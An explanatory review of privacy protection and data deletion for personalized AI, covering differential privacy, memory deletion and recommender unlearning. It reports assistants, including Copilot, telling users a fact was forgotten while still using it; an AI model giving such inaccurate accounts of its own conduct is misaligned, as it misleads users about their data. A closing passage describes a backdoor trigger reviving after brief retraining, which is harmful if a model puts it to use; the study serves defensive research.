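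In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked adapted models using a shadow model trained on a different part of the same dataset. At ε = 8, the attack on LoRA had an AUC of 0.69 on summarized chats and 0.73 on Enron emails. At ε = 0.1, which adds more noise, the AUCs were 0.50 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A better attack may exist.

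They also found that the same ε protected less when the private data resembled the base model's pretraining text. Attacks on LoRA at ε = 8 had an average AUC of 0.71 on such data and 0.64 on other data. This is a concern for personal adapters, because personal emails resemble much of what language models train on. However, some of the benchmark's figures must contain errors or chance effects. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 limits the AUC to about 0.52, yet several attacks on models trained at that setting scored above 0.7. The members and non-members may have differed in some way other than membership, or the training may not have met its stated guarantee.

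None of these experiments trains on one person's data. The smallest of the four collections in the table for RoBERTa has about 67,000 examples, and all four pool text from many people. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of work published up to November 10, 2026, identifies nine studies that directly test protection for what a system stores about a single user over time. All nine concern memory rather than learned parameters. The performance loss from DP in a real personal adapter is therefore unmeasured, and the noise example suggests that it would be much larger than in the tables above.

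The experiment closest to a personal dataset in size adds noise to votes instead of using DP-SGD. Duan and colleagues gave GPT-3 a set of 200 prompts, each with one private example, and counted its answers as votes on the labels of public texts. They added noise to the vote counts and used one of the labelled public texts as the example in a new prompt. One private record can change only one vote, so if the count is 150 "positive" to 50 "negative", a little noise hides the effect of any one record without changing the winner. On film reviews, the new prompt was 88.8% accurate at an ε of 0.18, compared with 93.8% for a prompt with the best private example and 76.3% for one with no example.

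The prompts usually agreed because each review has a right answer that most people would give. A vote might also preserve a user's preferences if most of their records point the same way, but it would lose a taste that shows in only two or three records.

### Facts that appear in many records

Record-level DP does not hide what many records have in common. Suppose one of Anna's parameters measures the share of her 100 messages that mention insulin. A single mention changes it by 0.01, and noise of 0.01 makes that change hard to detect. If 40 messages mention insulin, the noisy parameter is still about 0.40, and anyone who reads it can infer that she probably has diabetes.

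As with the 39 images per owner, the ε for a fact in k records is k times as large. Lin and colleagues' formula for δ multiplies it by a sum of k terms, 1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + …. With an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001 for each record, a fact in ten records has an ε of 10 and a δ of about 0.13, which amounts to no protection. A method designed for groups of records can have a better bound than this conversion gives, but the designer has to know which records belong together, and that is often unclear. For example, an email that Anna's correspondents quote in five replies is in six records.

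A person's accent is present in every recording they make, and their taste in films shows in most of their ratings. Record-level DP should therefore do little against attacks that infer such traits from weights or user vectors. It is more effective against attacks that target a single message or rating.

### Retraining spends the budget

Suppose Anna keeps writing messages, and every month the system retrains her adapter from scratch on all of them, each time at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. A thief who copies only December's adapter faces the full protection of ε = 1. A backup service that kept all twelve versions has twelve noisy views of her January messages and can average them to remove some of the noise. Adding the twelve values gives ε = 12 for the year, while an exact calculation for normally distributed noise gives about 4. If the system retrains every week, the two totals are 52 and 9.6.

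The system could instead keep training the old adapter on only the new messages. Each message then affects only one update, so its ε stays at 1 even if every version leaks. But the December update learns from perhaps 100 messages instead of 1,200, and its noise is twelve times as large. The guarantee also covers only single messages, so a fact that Anna mentions every month becomes easier to detect with each mention.

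Lin and colleagues describe a method with this kind of guarantee for a series of separate datasets, and warn that replaying old data outside the planned schedule can break the guarantee. Systems often replay old examples to keep a model from forgetting them. A personal adapter that trains only on recent messages might gradually lose Anna's older habits.

### Adding noise before anyone else sees the data

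A device can also add noise to the user's information before sending it to a provider. This is local DP, and it protects against the provider as well as thieves. If a hypernetwork trained on other people's data then computes an adapter from the noisy information, the adapter has the same guarantee, because the computation never uses the original information.

*Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to profiles that a phone adds to requests. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld. If two profiles have the same request and shared facts but different withheld facts, their probabilities of producing any given sent version differ by at most a factor of e^ε. The phone replaces each withheld fact with a category from a public list, such as a group of occupations. It chooses the category at random with probability proportional to e^(εs/2), where s is the category's similarity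 to the true fact on a scale from 0 to 1, so categories closer to the truth are more likely.

Suppose two categories have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7. With an ε of 32 for this fact, the phone is about 25 times as likely to choose the first as the second. With an ε of 1, it is only 1.1 times as likely, so the choice is almost random. The noise can mislead the model that answers the request. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, with a total ε of 64, the phone replaced internships in European cultural projects with "plant and machine operators".

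A shared fact can also reveal a withheld one. For example, a stated job as a cultural project manager reveals a good deal about those internships. A second version of the method, DP-BLOCK, therefore uses a small model to find such shared facts and randomizes them too. It also chooses related categories together so that the combination is plausible.

On 500 requests, with total ε from 2 to 8,192, DP-BLOCK revealed between 12% and 35% of the withheld facts and kept 89% of the shared ones. The simpler version kept 98% of the shared facts but usually revealed more of the withheld ones. Methods that add noise to the whole profile kept at most 18% of the shared facts when they revealed as little as DP-BLOCK. An ε of 8,192 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the low disclosure at that setting must come from the coarse categories, not the noise.

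Repeated requests use up the privacy budget here too. If the phone makes a new random choice for each of 100 requests at ε = 2, the total ε is 200, and the provider can see which category comes up most often. If the phone makes one choice and reuses it, the total stays at 2. Reuse works with the simpler version, but DP-BLOCK's choices can depend on the request, so the phone can't always reuse them.

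Noise can also protect stored text embeddings, which attackers can often turn back into words. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of local DP whose guarantee weakens with distance. Two texts whose embeddings are d apart must be indistinguishable up to a factor of e^(εd). At ε = 10, the factor is 2.7 for embeddings 0.1 apart but about 22,000 for embeddings 1 apart. The noise can hide small differences in wording while leaving the topic visible.

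Noise defenses usually add the same amount of noise to every coordinate of the embedding. Tsai and colleagues train a classifier to tell sentences with sensitive words from the same sentences without them, then add more noise to the coordinates the classifier relies on. The table shows how many names and other sensitive words an attack recovered from a set of sentences, and how well the embeddings still measured similarity in meaning.

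| ε | Words recovered, equal noise | Words recovered, targeted noise | Similarity score, equal noise | Similarity score, targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60% | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| 20 | 38% | 37% | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 22% | 19% | 61% | 65% |
| 5 | 7% | 4% | 29% | 34% |

Targeted noise protected words only a few percentage points better than equal noise, and no setting both kept the embeddings fully useful and kept the words safe. On clinical notes at ε = 10, targeted noise lowered the recovery of diseases from 70% to 18%, while equal noise lowered it to 23%. The extra protection applies mainly to the kinds of words the user listed in advance.

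Recommenders can treat user features the same way. Zhang and colleagues' method adds noise to both the user features and the training objective. Its main setting uses a total ε of 20 for features such as age, gender and average rating. To avoid splitting this among too many features, the system picks eight of a user's features at random, gives each an ε of 2.5 and replaces the rest with zeros. At a total ε of 0.5, it would keep only one feature, and the recommendations no longer reflected what users liked. For the objective, ε is 0.4, but this protects one training example (a film the user chose paired with one they didn't), so a user with many ratings gets much less protection.

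On 943 users of MovieLens, the share of held-out films that appeared in the top five recommendations fell from 36.5% to 33.3%. An attacker who saw users' film histories and recommendations could still infer their traits, though the attack's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.76 for gender, from 0.70 to 0.68 for age and from 0.28 to 0.26 for occupation. Against an ordinary recommender that doesn't use these traits, the attack scored 0.81 for gender, so part of the improvement only removes the extra leakage caused by using them.

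## Is deleting a user's parameters enough to forget the user?

When Anna closes her account, the provider can delete her vector or adapter in an instant. The system is then exactly as it would be if she had never joined, provided that two conditions hold:

- Training never used her data to change a shared parameter.
- No copy survives of her parameters, or of anything from which someone could rebuild them.

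Most recommenders fail the first condition. In the simplified recommender described earlier, each user and each film has one number. Suppose Anna, whose number is 2, rated a film 2, and Ben, whose number is 1, rated it 4. By the earlier formula, the film's number is (2×2 + 4×1) ÷ (2² + 1²) = 1.6. Without Anna's rating, it would be 4. If the provider deletes only Anna's number, the film's number stays at 1.6, and a new user whose number is 1 gets a prediction of 1.6 instead of 4. With thousands of ratings, Anna's effect on the film's number would be tiny, but removing it would still mean changing a shared parameter.

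A private adapter on a public base model can meet the first condition, because training it changes nothing else. It does not meet the condition if the provider also trains a shared task adapter on users' histories.

### A design built for deletion

Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft AI, published the Separable Expert Architecture in April 2026 to make deletion exact by design. Every user shares a frozen base model and four "expert" adapters, for security, programming, data analysis and general questions. The experts learned from collections such as vulnerability records and programming exercises, not from users' conversations. Everything personal is in the user's own directory, which contains three things:

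- **A routing bias** of four numbers, one per expert. For each request, a router decides how much weight each expert gets, say 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The system adds half of the user's bias and replaces any negative result with zero. A user with the bias (0.4, 0, −0.6, 0) gets 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.1. If the weights no longer add up to 1, the system rescales them.
- **Steering vectors**, which the system adds to the model's internal state at three of its layers. They come from pairs of answers that differ in a trait the user cares about, such as formality or length, and push the model towards the preferred side.
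- **A rank-4 adapter**, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers while the base model and the experts stay frozen.

Removing a user takes three steps:

1. **Verify.** The system answers some general prompts without loading the user's directory. It compares how often each token appears with a stored set of answers from the unpersonalized model.
2. **Delete.** It overwrites the directory with zeros and removes it.
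3. **Audit.** It logs the deletion, the time and the result of the check.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if one set of answers uses two words equally often and the other uses the first 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some divergence is normal. Schneider and colleagues measured a divergence of about 0.15 nats among unpersonalized answers, and a check passes if the divergence is at most twice that.

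They tested the design on two open models with four invented users. The mean divergence was about 0.21 nats for both models, and 82% to 89% of the checks passed. The pass rate depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold, in units of noise | Roughly, in nats | Checks passed, Phi-3.5-mini | Checks passed, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 24% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 51% | 60% |
| 2 (the setting used) | 0.30 | 82% | 89% |
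| 2.5 | 0.38 | 93% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 97% | 99% |

Schneider and colleagues describe the results as two clusters, with passes below 0.30 nats and failures above, and take the sharp boundary as evidence that nothing leaks partially. But the boundary is there because the pass threshold is about 0.30 nats. About 61% of the failures on Phi and 85% of those on Llama would pass at 2.5 units, so most failures are just above the threshold.

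Both sides of the comparison run the same shared weights without the user's directory, so the failures must come from chance or from the way the researchers computed the difference, not from a trace the user left. A pass is also weak evidence of forgetting. Suppose the provider had trained the security expert on Anna's messages and it had learned her doctor's name. Both sets of answers would come from that expert, so the check would pass as often as before. The check can detect only whether the system is still using her directory, for instance because of a software fault. Even that is uncertain, because Schneider and colleagues don't report the divergence with a directory loaded, and at three units of noise a loaded directory might pass too.

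They acknowledge that the check is only a sanity test and that the guarantee comes from the design. This holds in their experiment because the four users' data was never used to train the shared part. The guarantee would weaken if, as they propose next, the experts were updated from users' interactions with differentially private training. Differential privacy would limit what the experts keep about Anna, but deleting her directory would no longer remove everything the model had learned from her.

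The directory is also an easy target for theft, because it holds everything personal in one place. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend encryption, access controls and limits on how long a provider keeps the files.

### Copies that outlive the file

Overwriting a directory with zeros erases only one copy of it. Last night's backup contains another, and a second data centre or the user's old phone might too.

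Merged weights are harder to notice. To answer faster, a system can add an adapter to the base model's weights in advance and store the result, W′ = W + sBA. Deleting the files for A and B doesn't change W′, and anyone who also has the base model can subtract W from W′ to recover sBA, the adapter's whole effect. Schneider and colleagues' system merges the experts and the personal adapter into one adapter and cleans up merged adapters only later, so a user's influence could remain for a while after the directory is deleted.

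A hypernetwork's shared parameters retain the influence of the users it was trained on. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes training one in two phases. In the first, the part that reads a user's text learns to produce clearly different vectors for different users. In the second, each step takes a group of users, generates an adapter for each and adjusts the hypernetwork according to how well the adapters work. If Anna was in one of those groups, deleting her adapter leaves those adjustments in place. The first phase may be more worrying, since it trains the network to learn what distinguishes one person's language from another's. LINEUP's 32 shared adapters raise the same problem if the provider trained them on her history.

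If a provider deletes a user's adapter but keeps their profile text, a hypernetwork like that of Tan and colleagues will recreate the adapter when the system next needs it. Providers that train adapters directly also have a reason to keep the text. Schneider and colleagues note that a provider must regenerate every personal adapter when it changes the base model, which requires keeping the data or collecting it again.

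### Deleting memories from an assistant

Deleting the text is harder than it looks, because an assistant's answers and notes repeat what the user told it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows examples from three commercial assistants:

- A user told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget the fact, which came up again in the next exchange.
- Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and replied that it wouldn't keep it, but later used it again because it was still in the chat history.
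- With Gemini, a user could delete single prompts, but the assistant's replies to them still gave the information away.

These are single demonstrations, and Ohrimenko reported them to the companies, which may have changed their products since.

In another of Ohrimenko's examples, a user mentions living in Paris in message 1, and the assistant confirms this in message 2. Its replies in messages 4 and 8 draw on the location. If messages 1 and 2 are deleted, a reader can still work out the city from those replies. Limiting the model to the last five messages doesn't solve the problem, because when it writes message 8 it can still get the information from message 4, even though it no longer sees message 1.

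Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore records which earlier messages the model was given when it wrote each reply. If the user deletes a message, the system also deletes every reply the model wrote with that message as input, every reply that drew on those replies, and so on. To keep these chains short, it gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the request.

The experiments compared DeLLM with a model that keeps the whole conversation in its context and is instructed to remove information on request. The table gives the percentage of questions about the deleted facts that each system answered correctly before and after the deletion request. A model with no memory provides a baseline for how many answers can be guessed.

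| Model and system | Facts about invented authors | Facts about the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, whole conversation | 75% → 70% | 100% → 96% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, DeLLM | 95% → 27.5% | 100% → 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, no memory | 32.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano, whole conversation | 89% → 95% | 100% → 98.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, DeLLM | 92.5% → 37.5% | 100% → 2.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, no memory | 35% | 1.7% |

The whole-conversation model was bound to do badly because it has no way to delete anything. A fairer baseline searches for messages similar to the deleted fact and removes those as well. To match DeLLM's deletion rate, it had to remove so much that its accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to about 26%, while DeLLM's did not fall.

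DeLLM tracks only what the model wrote. A user who lives in Paris may also mention running along the Seine, and that message doesn't depend on any other. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much such hints reveal. They wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations, along with ordinary messages that reveal each secret only when combined. In one case, the secret is that a company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. A contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, a dinner record names her husband and a staff list gives his job.

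In one experiment, a language model worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets from the surviving evidence after the messages that stated them had been deleted. When a language model chose ten more messages to delete, the share fell only to between 39% and 76%, although three well-chosen deletions are enough on average. This is close to a worst case, because the attacker receives exactly the relevant messages. But the assistant's own answers greatly understated the leakage. In the simplest of the five memory systems, the assistant could answer only 8% to 11% of the questions after the clean-up, while 41% to 46% of the secrets were still recoverable from its store.

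Deleting a message and retraining a user's personal adapter on the rest may not remove a fact that the message contained, because the adapter can learn the same fact from the remaining messages.

### Destroying the key

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model summarize the conversations and list facts from them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched everything on disk. Ordinary deletion left 70 of the 71 recoverable. The model had copied 60 of them word for word into its own notes. In a smaller run, the researchers also found deleted rows in unused parts of the database and deleted vectors in the search index. In mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, the delete operation writes the old text into a history file.

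When each item was encrypted under its own key, destroying a deleted message's key still left 67 secrets readable, because the model's notes had separate keys. In Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, a note's key depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the note. Destroying one message's key therefore makes every note derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. An attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered none of the 71 secrets.

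The drawback is that notes containing none of the deleted information are lost too. If a user deletes a random fraction p of their messages, a note written from f messages survives with probability about (1 − p)^f. At p = 1%, that is 96% for a note based on four messages and 37% for one based on a hundred. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 3.8% of the notes written from four messages at a time and 73% of those written from whole sessions and earlier summaries. Having the model rewrite the lost notes from the surviving messages restored the quality of its answers.

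Ameur and colleagues don't cover model weights, but their rule clearly implies that deleting any one message requires discarding the user's adapter and training a new one, because the adapter was trained on the user's entire history. Forgetting a whole user is simpler. The provider can encrypt Anna's adapter, vectors and text under her own key and destroy the key when she leaves, which also makes the backups unreadable. This doesn't remove unencrypted copies, such as a merged model in a server's memory, or her influence on shared parameters.

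### What the law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". According to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025), this typically means within one month, though an organization can extend the deadline by two months. It is harder to determine whether a model's parameters are personal data.

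Per-user parameters are nearly always personal data. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy authorities, concluded that a model designed to provide personal data about the people it learned from can't count as anonymous. Its example was a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. An adapter that imitates one user's writing is very similar. The opinion also states that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, so a user vector should still count as personal data when nobody can interpret it by looking at it.

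For shared parameters, the EDPB leaves national authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. The authorities should consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, including direct access to the model. Tests can only show that a model resists the attacks tried.

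By this standard, a hypernetwork trained on Anna's messages may hold her personal data, in which case deleting her adapter would not fully satisfy her request. Some authorities had taken a more lenient view before the EDPB's opinion. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data, because training turns text into general statistical patterns. The Danish authority made a similar assumption in a 2023 guide.

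California's AB 1008 changed the state's definition of personal information to specify, from January 1, 2025, that such information can exist in AI systems, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. The wording covers "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, instead named the weights of neural networks.

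*Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, explains why the change matters for deletion. The law doesn't define "system", which could mean the model or the whole product around it. A legislative analysis of the bill suggested four ways to comply with a deletion request: filtering the system's inputs and outputs, leaving the person's information out of the training data, fine-tuning the model, or editing its parameters directly. If filtering is enough, a provider could leave Anna's traces in the shared parameters and block them from the output, but it would have to keep her information to recognize what to block. If the law treats the model itself as containing personal information, filtering may not be enough.

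An assistant with Anna's adapter loaded can output facts about her, so it should fall under California's wording. A recommender's user vector is less clear, since the system outputs films, not facts about the user. The law's list of formats also includes encrypted files, as a memo from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2024), shows. So a provider that destroys the key but leaves the encrypted files in its backups can't be certain that California would count this as deletion, even though nobody could read the files any more.

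## How can a user's influence be removed from the shared parameters?

The provider also has to change the shared parameters to what they would have been without Anna's data, unless the system kept users' data apart from the start, as Schneider and colleagues' design does. The reference method is full retraining, in which the provider discards the model and trains a new one on everyone else's data. Other methods try to match or approximate this result with less computation.

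### One film and three users

Take the one-number recommender from the previous section again, now with a third user and a penalty. Ben's number is 1 and he rated a film 4. Anna's number is 2 and she rated it 2. Carla's number is 1 and she rated it 3. With a penalty of 1 times the film's squared number, and the users' numbers held fixed, the best number for the film is

(1×4 + 2×2 + 1×3) ÷ (1² + 2² + 1² + 1) = 11/7 ≈ 1.57

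Without Anna's rating, the film's number is (1×4 + 1×3) ÷ (1² + 1² + 1) = 7/3 ≈ 2.33. Deleting only Anna's number leaves the film's at 1.57, so anyone who knows Ben's and Carla's numbers and ratings can tell that somebody else rated the film.

Exact deletion takes little computation here. A provider that has kept the two sums, 11 and 7, subtracts Anna's share of each (2×2 = 4 and 2² = 4) and divides 7 by 3. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to image classifiers in which only a regression of this kind is trained. Across 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error. Solving again from the updated sums was 52 to 70 times faster than retraining on 45,000 images. The restriction to regression has drawbacks, though. With hand-designed image features, the classifier was only 49% accurate on a standard dataset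 of ten kinds of object. With features from a pretrained network, it was 98% accurate, but the deletion guarantee doesn't cover the data used to train that network.

In a recommender, subtracting Anna's share from the film's sums removes only part of her influence. Ben's number depends on the film's number, so it should change too, and so should the numbers of the other films he rated. Full retraining carries these effects through the whole system. The remaining ratings can also restore information that the system was supposed to remove, as Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning*. For example, if Anna stays on the site but deletes her rating of one film, a retrained system may still recommend it to her because people with similar tastes love it. The recommendation alone therefore doesn't prove that the deletion failed.

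### Retraining one part of the data

Sharded training makes retraining cheaper by planning for it:

1. Before training, the provider divides the data into parts called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and combines their predictions.
3. When someone leaves, it retrains only the models whose shards contain that person's data.

The SISA method divides the data at random. RecEraser, a version for recommenders, groups similar data and learns how much weight to give the model trained on each group.

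Suppose Ben and Anna are in one shard and Carla is in another. The film's number is 8/6 ≈ 1.33 in the first and 3/2 = 1.5 in the second, for an average of 1.42. When Anna leaves, the provider refits the first shard, which gives 2, and the average becomes 1.75. This is exactly what the sharded system would have had without Anna. It is well below the 2.33 from fitting Ben and Carla together, because the penalty pulls the number more strongly towards zero when a shard has little data.

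Real sharded recommenders also lose accuracy, even if no user is ever removed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning*, compared a neural-network recommender trained on all of MovieLens-1M with RecEraser using eight shards. The ordinary model included the right film among its ten recommendations in 62% of test cases, compared with 40% for RecEraser.

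The time saved by sharding disappears when many people leave at once. If a provider divides users among ten shards and 20 of them leave, the chance that a given shard loses nobody is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the provider will have to retrain about nine of the ten. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function*, removed a random 1% of the training data from a graph-based recommender for books. Full retraining took 173 seconds, while RecEraser, a sharding method, took 318. Sharding works best when requests arrive one at a time and the provider handles each separately.

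Grouping similar data also weakens the claim that removal is exact. RecEraser forms its shards using vectors trained on everyone's data, so Anna's ratings may have affected who went into which shard. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur et al., 2025) raises this objection to a similar method for language models. Removing one person can change the groups, and an exact method would then have to regroup the data and retrain from scratch.

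### Estimating the change with influence functions

An influence function estimates how the parameters would change if some data were missing, without any retraining. It uses the gradient g of the deleted data's loss, which measures how strongly that data pulls on the current parameters, and the curvature H of the total loss, which measures how strongly all the data together resists a change. The estimate is:

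new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹g

When the film's number is 1.57, the system predicts 3.14 for Anna, who gave a 2. With half the squared error as the loss, g is 2 × (3.14 − 2) = 2.29. The curvature H is 7, the denominator of the fraction above. The estimate is therefore 1.57 + 2.29/7 = 1.90, which closes only 43% of the gap to the exact answer, 2.33, because H still includes Anna's data. Without her data the curvature is 3, and the result is 1.57 + 2.29/3 = 2.33, which is exact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method uses this version of the formula.

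The error shrinks as each person's share of the data gets smaller. If 1,000 other users with the number 1 had rated the film, removing Anna would lower the curvature from 1,005 to 1,001, and the estimate would close 99.6% of the gap. So the method leaves the most influence behind on rarely rated items, where one person's rating has the most effect.

Li and colleagues' method, SCIF, changes this formula in two ways. It replaces each deleted rating with the user's average rating instead of removing it, so g becomes the difference between two gradients. It also updates only the vectors of the users who are leaving. To justify this second change, Li and colleagues retrained a recommender on MovieLens-1M with up to 10% of the users removed. The leaving users' vectors changed a great deal, while the other parameters barely changed.

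That comparison averages over all the film vectors, so it could miss a large change in the few vectors that depended on one person. In the three-user example, SCIF would leave the film's number at 1.57. When someone closes their account, the provider deletes their user vector anyway, so SCIF removes nothing further from the shared parameters.

When 5% of users left, SCIF was 28.5 times faster than retraining, while the ordinary influence function was 7.7 times faster and RecEraser was 5.2 times faster. SCIF's hit rate for ten recommendations was 57% on MovieLens-1M, compared with 62% for retraining, and 73% on a set of Amazon music purchases, compared with 79%.

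Zhang and colleagues' method, IFRU, also changes the item vectors. It adds a second gradient for graph-based recommenders, which compute a user's final vector partly by averaging the vectors of the items the user chose. Removing one choice then changes the predictions for the user's other choices even before any parameter changes. Zhang and colleagues call this the spillover influence:

new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹(g_direct + g_spillover)

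For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. IFRU finds H⁻¹g without building the full matrix, by repeatedly multiplying H by a trial vector, which takes much less computation. For matrix factorization on the book ratings, this took 0.014 seconds, compared with 51 seconds using the full matrix, and gave the same accuracy.

IFRU also skips parameters that the deletion hardly affects. It scores the importance of each vector and updates only those with the highest scores. For example, if a user made five choices and deletes one, their vector scores 1/5. If three people chose the deleted item, its vector scores 1/3. If one of the other two people made four choices, their vector scores 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Skipping five sixths of all parameters changed accuracy only slightly.

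To test how completely IFRU removes data, Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels on 1% or 2% of the training data, so that liked items counted as disliked and vice versa, and then deleted those records. Removing false data should make a recommender more accurate. For electronics on Amazon, the AUC (here the chance that the recommender ranks an item the user liked above one they disliked) was 0.6192 with the false data, 0.6266 after retraining and 0.6263 after IFRU. Across two datasets and two recommenders, IFRU achieved on average between 88% and 103% of retraining's improvement, in well under a second. This percentage compares average accuracy, so it can exceed 100% and doesn't measure how much of the data's influence was removed. A model can match a retrained model's average accuracy and still reveal something about particular users.

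### Learned and faster methods since 2025

Chen, Xia and Huang (2025), in *Pre-training for Recommendation Unlearning*, train a network in advance to predict the effect of a deletion. During training, they repeatedly pick random interactions and treat them as deleted. The network learns to adjust the user and item vectors so that the deleted pairs score low while the other predictions stay accurate. When a real deletion request arrives, the network adjusts the vectors in one pass, and the provider can then fine-tune them for a few rounds.

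The method was more than ten times faster than retraining. On MovieLens-1M, with a graph-based recommender, it found 22.8% of users' held-out films in its top 20 recommendations, against 22.9% for retraining and 20.3% for RecEraser. Chen and colleagues also planted unlikely interactions, deleted them, and measured how much this lowered the membership probability that an attack assigned to them. Retraining cut it by a factor of 9.8 and their method by a factor of 6.5, but two influence-function methods cut it by a factor of less than 1.1. On a set of location check-ins with a different recommender, the factors were 15.4 for retraining and 4.4 for their method. However, the prediction network adds another shared component that holds Anna's influence, because it has trainable numbers for every user and item, fitted on everyone's interactions.

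*Obliviate*, by Prakash, Singh and colleagues (2026), estimates the influence-function change with much less computation by replacing the curvature with statistics that the training algorithm has already collected for each parameter. It stores the change as a low-rank adapter on top of the old vectors. It then trains this adapter to rank deleted items below items the user never chose, while keeping predictions on a sample of other interactions close to the old model's.

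Prakash and colleagues added false interactions for 20% of users and then deleted them. The table below shows the results for matrix factorization on MovieLens-1M. Recall is the share of a user's held-out films that appear in the top 20 recommendations. Each method's baseline is the model it started from, and the last column is calculated from the recall figures.

| Method | Retraining time | Unlearning time | Recall with false data | Recall after unlearning | Recall after retraining | Share of retraining's gain |
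|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFRU | 975 s | 34 s | 17.95% | 18.03% | 18.88% | 9% |
| RRL, which reverses the learning of the deleted data | 534 s | 18 s | 18.90% | 18.97% | 20.23% | 5% |
| *Obliviate* | 534 s | 20 s | 18.90% | 19.32% | 20.23% | 32% |

IFRU recovered only 9% of retraining's gain here, although its developers had measured at least 88% on average. The main reason is probably that influence functions assume a small change, while this test removed false data from a fifth of all users. *Obliviate* did better, recovering a third of the gain. SISA and RecEraser, which use sharding, took 534 and 509 seconds to remove the data, slightly longer than training their models from scratch.

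Prakash and colleagues describe keeping the correction in a separate adapter as modular and reversible. This is a drawback for privacy, because anyone who removes the adapter gets back the old model with Anna's influence intact. To prevent this, the provider would have to merge the adapter into the vectors and destroy every copy of the original vectors.

Several recent methods also aim for a different result than retraining would give. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) treats unlearning as lowering the rank of the items to forget. But a system that had never seen Anna's rating of a film would have no reason to rank that film especially low. If the film drops far below others that suit her taste, its low rank is a sign that she deleted her rating.

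### Testing whether the influence is gone

Researchers usually test whether deletion is complete by running a membership attack on the deleted records. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to decide from a user's vector and the average vector of their items whether the user was in the training data. On MovieLens-1M, the attack's AUC against a neural-network recommender was 0.804 before any deletion. After 5% of users were removed, it was 0.565 with retraining and 0.578 with SCIF.

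The target is 0.565, the attack's score on the retrained model, rather than 0.5, because an attack can do slightly better than chance for reasons unrelated to membership. SCIF comes close to this target, but the attacking network's input includes the user vector, which is the only vector SCIF rewrites. The average item vector is the same before and after, and the network is likely to give it little weight if the user vector provides a clearer signal. A better test would look for Anna's ratings in the film vectors.

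A test can also miss remaining traces because its attack is too weak. *P-MIA* (2025) used students' learned profiles to attack models that estimate which skills each student has mastered. No fast unlearning method reduced the attack's success to the near-random level that retraining achieved. The methods did better at forgetting 1% of the data than 10%.

Even a perfect attack on a model's outputs can't confirm that a user's influence is gone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model, there is another with exactly the same outputs whose hidden layers still contain everything the original model had learned, because the weights connecting the extra information to the output are zero. They also tested 14 ways to make a network forget the handwritten digit 3. Almost all of them cut its accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, including the trivial method of deleting the output for 3, which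 leaves every hidden layer unchanged. When the hidden layers were measured, every approximate method differed on at least one test from five networks trained without any 3s. Some methods left too much information about the digit, and others erased more than retraining would.

A second experiment shows how quickly hidden information can return. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a network on images, 1% of which carried a trigger that makes the network give a chosen answer. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate from 77–100% to 1.5–7.8%. After an edit to the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean images and eight with the trigger brought the rate back to 76–100%. In a network that had never seen the trigger, the rate stayed at 1–2%. Li, Chen and colleagues similarly found in *Sleeping Secrets* that extra training made a language model output more email addresses.

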